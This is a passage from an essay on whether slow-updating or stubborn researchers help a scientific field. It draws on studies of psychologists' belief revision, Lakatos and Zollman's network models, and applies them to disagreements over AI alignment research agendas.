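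The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially and in the right direction, but less than the evidence warranted. In a hypothetical example, someone is 70 percent sure that an effect is real, then sees a replication result that is ten times as likely if it isn't. The odds go from 7:3 to 7:30, so their confidence should fall to 19 percent. If they treat the result as only about three times as likely, they end at 42 percent. They now think the effect probably isn't real, but they are still more than twice as confident in it as they should be.

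Motivated reasoning is only one possible cause, and McDiarmid designed the study to distinguish it from others. People generally give too much weight to whatever they learned first, whether or not they like it. A psychologist might also have good reasons to distrust a replication, such as a change in the procedure. If motivated reasoning were the cause, people would change their beliefs less when they had a personal investment in the finding, and they would criticize a replication's method only after its result disappointed them. They would also change their beliefs less than they had predicted. To test this last possibility, the study asked some participants in advance how various results would affect their beliefs.

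The psychologists in the study changed their beliefs less than the evidence warranted, whether it should have raised their confidence or lowered it. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), an announcement from a co-author's university, reports that they were good at predicting how their beliefs would change. The published study found no evidence that personal investment made people change their beliefs less, or that they became more critical of a replication when doing so would have protected their existing beliefs. People who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their minds slightly more.

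This is the best counterevidence to the laboratory studies of motivated reasoning and perception, because the participants were scientists judging real findings in their own discipline. It suggests that researchers are generally slow to change their minds about research, but not especially slow when they have something to lose. However, most participants were presumably judging other people's findings, and few could have had a career that depended on a single finding. The comparison with Bayes' rule also assumes that people should take the replications at face value. A participant who knew of ten other studies supporting an effect would be right to change their mind less than the model implies.

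Two related studies are harder to interpret. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, psychologists' average belief in a theory rose with the number of significant results they saw, from 25 percent with none to 33 percent with one. Whether eight points is too few depends on how often such experiments produce significant results when the theory is true. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, teams analysed data on whether religious people report greater well-being. Beforehand 74 percent of the teams thought this likely, and afterwards 95 percent did. Only 10 percent became less convinced. The teams may have found what they hoped to find, or their initial expectation may have been correct and the data supported it.

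Ordinary slow updating could account for much of what critics of alignment research describe. Suppose a researcher gives her agenda an 80 percent chance of being useful and hears an argument that is three times as likely to look this strong if the agenda is useless as if it is useful. She should drop to 57 percent. If she gives the argument half its proper weight, as the psychologist in the earlier example did, she drops only to 70. She carries on with her work, and the critic thinks that she flinched or is holding a belief fixed. But she would have been just as slow to accept an equally strong argument in the agenda's favour, and two more arguments of the same strength, even at half weight, would bring her down to about 43 percent.

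The replications also gave McDiarmid's participants a large new experiment with a numerical result, which alignment researchers rarely get. Nobody can calculate how much Soares's argument for a sharp left turn should change anyone's view, because people disagree about how strong it is. Alignment researchers could more easily copy the other half of the design, predicting how much they will change their minds. Before Nanda's team tested sparse autoencoders against probes, its members could have written down how much each possible result would change their view of the agenda. If any of them had then changed their view much less than they predicted, a critic would have had better evidence of resistance than a refusal to be persuaded in conversation.

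## Whether a field gains from researchers who will not be persuaded

The psychologists who gave replication results too little weight ended up with less accurate beliefs than they could have had, but their field may still be better off with some researchers who are slow to change their minds. When a good idea looks bad at first, somebody has to keep working on it long enough to find out that it is good, and a person who responds perfectly to the early evidence will have given it up.

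### A standard that allows comebacks

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos wanted to tell good research from bad without condemning every scientist who ignores a refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, and a belt of secondary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Protecting the core this way is clamping, adopted openly as a method, and Lakatos did not object to it in itself.

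Lakatos judged a programme by where its changes led. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. Newton's physics allowed Edmond Halley to predict when and where a comet would return decades later. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures away. Lakatos thought this had happened to Marxism. Its supporters had predicted that workers would become poorer, and when living standards rose, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism.

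Many alignment researchers are trying to build something, so predictions are not always the right test of their work. Lakatos applied another test to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Lakatos complained that Carnap ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's programme looked busy because he kept solving problems, but more and more of them were created by his earlier attempts. The same could happen in interpretability. Someone who spends a year making sparse autoencoder features easier to label has solved a problem that only users of sparse autoencoders have. That may be a useful step, but several such years in a row would be a bad sign.

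Degenerating programmes can recover, and Lakatos accepted that a scientist can rationally stay with one if she admits how badly it is doing. For example, in 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large gains in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

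Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that such a forgiving standard gives no guidance if scientists may stay with a degenerating programme for as long as they like. But he also argued that if funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. He compared the forgiving standard to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise research, not to advise scientists or funders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no fuller answer in his surviving letters and considers the problem still open.

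A critic who calls an alignment agenda useless may be right that it is doing badly, but it doesn't follow that a particular researcher should leave. Her leaving changes little if she is one of 500 people working on the agenda, but it may end the only test the idea will get if she is one of two.

### Dividing the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied how a community should divide its members among rival methods. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), he concluded that scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than those who seek only truth.

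An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose ten scientists can each use method A or method B. If all ten use A, it has a 70 percent chance of success. If two of them move to B, A's chance falls only to 68 percent, and B gets a 20 percent chance. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then

1 − 0.32 × 0.80 = 74 percent,

assuming that the two succeed or fail independently. The community does better if it splits, but a scientist who just wants to use the method most likely to work will choose A.

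Suppose that each successful method earns a prize of 100, which its users share equally. While all ten use A, each can expect 7. If one moves to B, where a lone researcher has a 12 percent chance of success, she can expect 12. If she wants credit, she therefore has reason to move to the neglected method, even though she knows it will probably fail.

The example depends on people getting less credit as more of them use the same method. Alignment researchers at AI companies live on salaries, which don't shrink much when another hundred people join the same agenda. A theorist who solved alignment alone would surely become famous, but she would need an income until then.

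### How fast agreement can go wrong

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) begins with a mistake about stomach ulcers. Since the 1870s, some doctors had blamed bacteria and others acid. In 1954 a prominent specialist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. His study convinced most researchers, who turned to the acid explanation. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

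The philosopher Kevin Zollman doesn't blame the researchers, because each had responded sensibly to a large and careful study. But nearly all of them responded the same way, so hardly anyone was left to discover the error.

Researchers can drop a useful method because its early trials were unlucky. Suppose a method succeeds 60 percent of the time, and researchers drop it if it succeeds in at most 4 of its first 10 trials. The chance that they drop it is about 17 percent. If two groups test the method separately and ignore each other's results, the chance that both drop it is only about 3 percent. The extra trials explain only part of this improvement, because if the two groups pooled their 20 trials and dropped the method after 8 or fewer successes, the risk would still be about 6 percent.

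Keeping the groups apart has a price, which appears when the method is a poor one that succeeds only 40 percent of the time:

| Arrangement | Everyone drops the good method | Someone keeps the poor method |
|---|---|---|
| One group, 10 trials | 17% | 37% |
| Two groups that pool 20 trials | 6% | 40% |
| Two groups that ignore each other | 3% | 60% |

The groups also have to talk eventually, because there is a 28 percent chance that exactly one of them drops the good method. That group can only learn of its mistake from the other.

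Zollman built a computer model in which researchers repeatedly choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 49.9 percent of the time. For each method, a researcher has two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of remembered successes and failures, and she expects the method to succeed α/(α + β) of the time. These numbers start out random. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method she currently thinks is better. She then adds the successes to α and the failures to β, both from her own trials and from those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

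No researcher in the model tests a method she thinks is worse. If early bad luck leads everyone to drop the better method, they stop getting evidence about it, and they will return to it only if the other method starts to do worse than they expected.

After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether the whole group had settled on the better method. Groups did best when each person saw the results of only two neighbours, and worst when everybody saw everyone's results, because a misleading run of results then reached all the members at once.

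He then made the researchers more stubborn by giving them larger starting values of α and β. Three failures lower a researcher's estimate from 50 to 29 percent if she starts with α = β = 2, but only to 49.9 percent if she starts with α = β = 500. Among very stubborn researchers the ranking reversed. The fully connected groups did best, because their members needed a great deal of evidence to change their minds and received it. In the poorly connected groups, stubborn researchers often still disagreed after all 10,000 rounds.

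So a group can gain from stubborn members or from poor communication, but it is harmed by having both. Alignment researchers mostly publish openly and read the same forums, so by this model they can tolerate some very stubborn colleagues. This conclusion fails if the commenter in the 2024 thread was right that critics often dismiss work they haven't read.

Other modellers later found that Zollman's result about communication depends on his model's exact settings, and concluded that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice. The two methods in his model are also extremely hard to tell apart. When one is clearly better, or each round produces more data, most groups find the better method however they are organised.

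### A moderate amount of bias

One of those challengers, Cailin O'Connor, later worked with Nathan Gabriel on a model of confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Their chapter *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) describes the result. They kept most of Zollman's model but let researchers reject their colleagues' data. If a researcher thinks a result had probability λ, given her present beliefs, she accepts it with probability

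λᵗ,

where t measures her intolerance. When t is zero, she accepts everything. Given a result that she thought had a 5 percent chance, she accepts it 22 percent of the time if t is 0.5, 5 percent of the time if t is 1, and 0.25 percent of the time if t is 2. She never rejects her own data.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran the model 1,000 times for each setting, again with success rates of 50 and 49.9 percent. The more biased the researchers were, the more often the group agreed on the better method. The reason resembles Zollman's. Biased researchers keep testing a method that the others would have abandoned too soon. Groups with more biased researchers also took longer to agree, sometimes much longer.

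In this version, even a very biased researcher accepts unwelcome data now and then, so the two sides keep influencing each other. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which researchers discard every result they consider less likely than a fixed threshold. Many groups then split permanently into two camps, each rejecting the other's results as too unlikely. When the threshold was strict, fewer researchers ended up with the right belief than if they had no bias.

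The two versions roughly match two descriptions of real researchers. The psychologists who changed their beliefs in response to replications, but by too little, have the bias that helps in the model. The harmful bias is closer to that of Carol, who in Wentworth's account finds a new excuse whenever somebody refutes her last one.

Relying on the helpful kind would be risky. In a later talk at the London School of Economics, Zollman presented a model in which biased scientists did better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who talked to whom could make the same community do abysmally. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues more generally that biased inquiry can make a group more reliable even when it harms the individual's thinking.

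A group can get the same benefit without anyone being biased. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups did well when members sometimes copied a solution that was better than their own but not the best available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that inertia, garbled communication and sparse networks all help in the same way, by keeping several solutions in use for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) suggests that funding bodies could spread researchers across topics.

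This last suggestion also partly answers Feyerabend. A researcher can admit that her programme is doing badly, and a funder can still pay a few people to continue it because nobody else will. Lakatos's standard would then affect how many people work on a programme without requiring everyone to leave. The funder still has to decide how many people to pay and for how long, but no one has to believe the programme is better than it is.

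### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests a version of this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

The three economists took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life. They treated the articles closest in content to each paper as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The two sets had followed similar paths before the deaths.

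| Papers published in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1 percent by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter by citations | −3% (could be chance) |

After five years, the growth in work by non-collaborators had made up for the decline among collaborators. Most of that growth came from people new to the subfield, who took up its central topics but mostly didn't build on the star's work.

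Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. After a star died, former collaborators could still keep outsiders out, and fewer entered when those collaborators held positions that influenced funding or publication. In the abstract of an earlier version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

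Nobody measured what the star scientists believed, so the study doesn't show that they rejected good arguments. Earlier studies had found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. Citations are also a better measure of influence than of truth, and the economists warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently.

Still, the study identifies a harm that the models leave out. In Zollman's model, a stubborn researcher keeps her own method alive without preventing anyone from trying another, but a famous researcher in a real field may keep other people's methods out just by being there. If alignment is similar, a stubborn junior researcher on an unpopular agenda does little harm, while a stubborn leader of a popular one may do a lot.

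We also shouldn't expect newcomers to arrive whenever an eminent alignment researcher leaves. Unlike a death, a departure can be evidence of how good the research was, and Kosoy thought that MIRI's retreat from agent foundations had put people off the whole approach.

### Productive mistakes

Adam Shimi, who had complained in 2021 that critics of prosaic alignment gave few details, also defended what he called productive mistakes. He thinks researchers reach a solution through many ideas that look weird and insufficient. They correct and adapt these ideas, and often keep only a small part of them. He expects this even when the problem is aligning very powerful AI. One reader took him to mean that nobody can get all the hidden information about the problem in one attempt, so researchers should approach it from many angles and ask what they could learn from each flawed idea.

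Besides asking whether an agenda would work, critics can therefore ask what people would learn from its failure. DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders does well on the second question, because the team learned something about why the autoencoders did worse than simple probes and published it.

A mistake is productive only if somebody notices it. Researchers who are certain that their work is valuable will struggle to learn from its failure, so Shimi's argument is a much better case for trying a variety of approaches than for stubbornness. His tolerance probably has limits, too. The same reader expected him to consider an approach doomed if it contradicted certain basic arguments, such as the argument that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire power and resources.

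Another reader objected that Shimi assumed alignment was solvable. Mathematicians spent centuries looking for a general formula that would solve fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots, until Abel and Ruffini showed that none exists. Further productive mistakes would have been a waste of time. The reader thought a community that hopes to solve a problem should have at least a few oddballs trying to prove it can't be solved, because otherwise all its work depends on the assumption that it can. Shimi told him privately that he was open to such arguments.

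In a separate discussion, a commenter said alignment has no settled standards for good work. He predicted that people would eventually throw out more than 80 percent of its output, and called this arguably a best case for such a field. Shimi could accept that figure, since he expects only a small part of most ideas to survive. The problem is that finding that part takes a long time.

### When time is short

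Benson-Tilsen largely grants Shimi's point when he says that work on easy problems would eventually solve the real ones. But he replies that the deadline is too near, and that a solution needs ideas about minds that nobody has had yet.

The models can't settle this, because the researchers in them have plenty of time. Zollman's ran for 10,000 rounds, and Gabriel and O'Connor let each group continue until it stopped changing. Suppose instead that a quick community settles on a method in 2 years and picks one that works in 80 percent of cases, while a patient community takes 10 years and picks one that works in 95 percent. Each year there is some chance that dangerous AI arrives before the community has settled on a method.

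| Yearly chance that dangerous AI arrives | Quick community is ready in time | Patient community is ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 86% |
| 2% | 77% | 78% |
| 10% | 65% | 33% |

Patience is no longer worthwhile once the discount rate on future results is slightly above 2 percent a year. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has a rate well above that, and so has reason to worry about the delay that stubborn researchers cause.

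But a short deadline is also a problem for Benson-Tilsen, because it counts against slow theoretical work as much as against a long series of easy steps. MIRI gave up on agent foundations for this reason. His argument therefore needs the second premise, that the popular methods are very unlikely to reach the missing ideas. Suppose the quick community picks a working method only 5 percent of the time. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, it now succeeds 4 percent of the time, while the patient community still succeeds 33 percent of the time. So the deadline matters, but people still have to argue about whether the popular methods can work.

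A short deadline also leaves no time to try methods one after another. The researchers in Zollman's model can return to a neglected method after 1,000 rounds, but alignment researchers may have to try several at once or never try some of them. This is a reason to put people on different approaches now, instead of waiting for a stubborn minority to prove everyone else wrong.

### When nearly everyone has the same approach

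The researchers in Zollman's model and in Gabriel and O'Connor's model start with random opinions, so both methods usually have supporters. If each of ten researchers has an even chance of preferring the better method, the chance that none of them does is 0.1 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance, the chance that none does is 60 percent. Stubbornness doesn't help in that case, because everyone sticks with the worse method and nobody collects evidence about the better one.

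Alignment is closer to the second case, because most people work on prosaic methods, and theorists who see no progress tend to leave. For such a field, the models give a reason to want stubborn people in the minority but hardly any to want more of them in the majority.

The models also assume that every trial fairly tests what the researchers care about, but experiments on present AI systems may not. If their results are misleading, running more of them will only make everyone more confident in the wrong method. In that case, a dissenter helps if she has another source of evidence, such as a proof or a different kind of experiment, but not if she only refuses to believe the results.

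This argument holds even if the minority is wrong, and it applies to more than theorists. A field made up mostly of theorists would need some stubborn experimenters.
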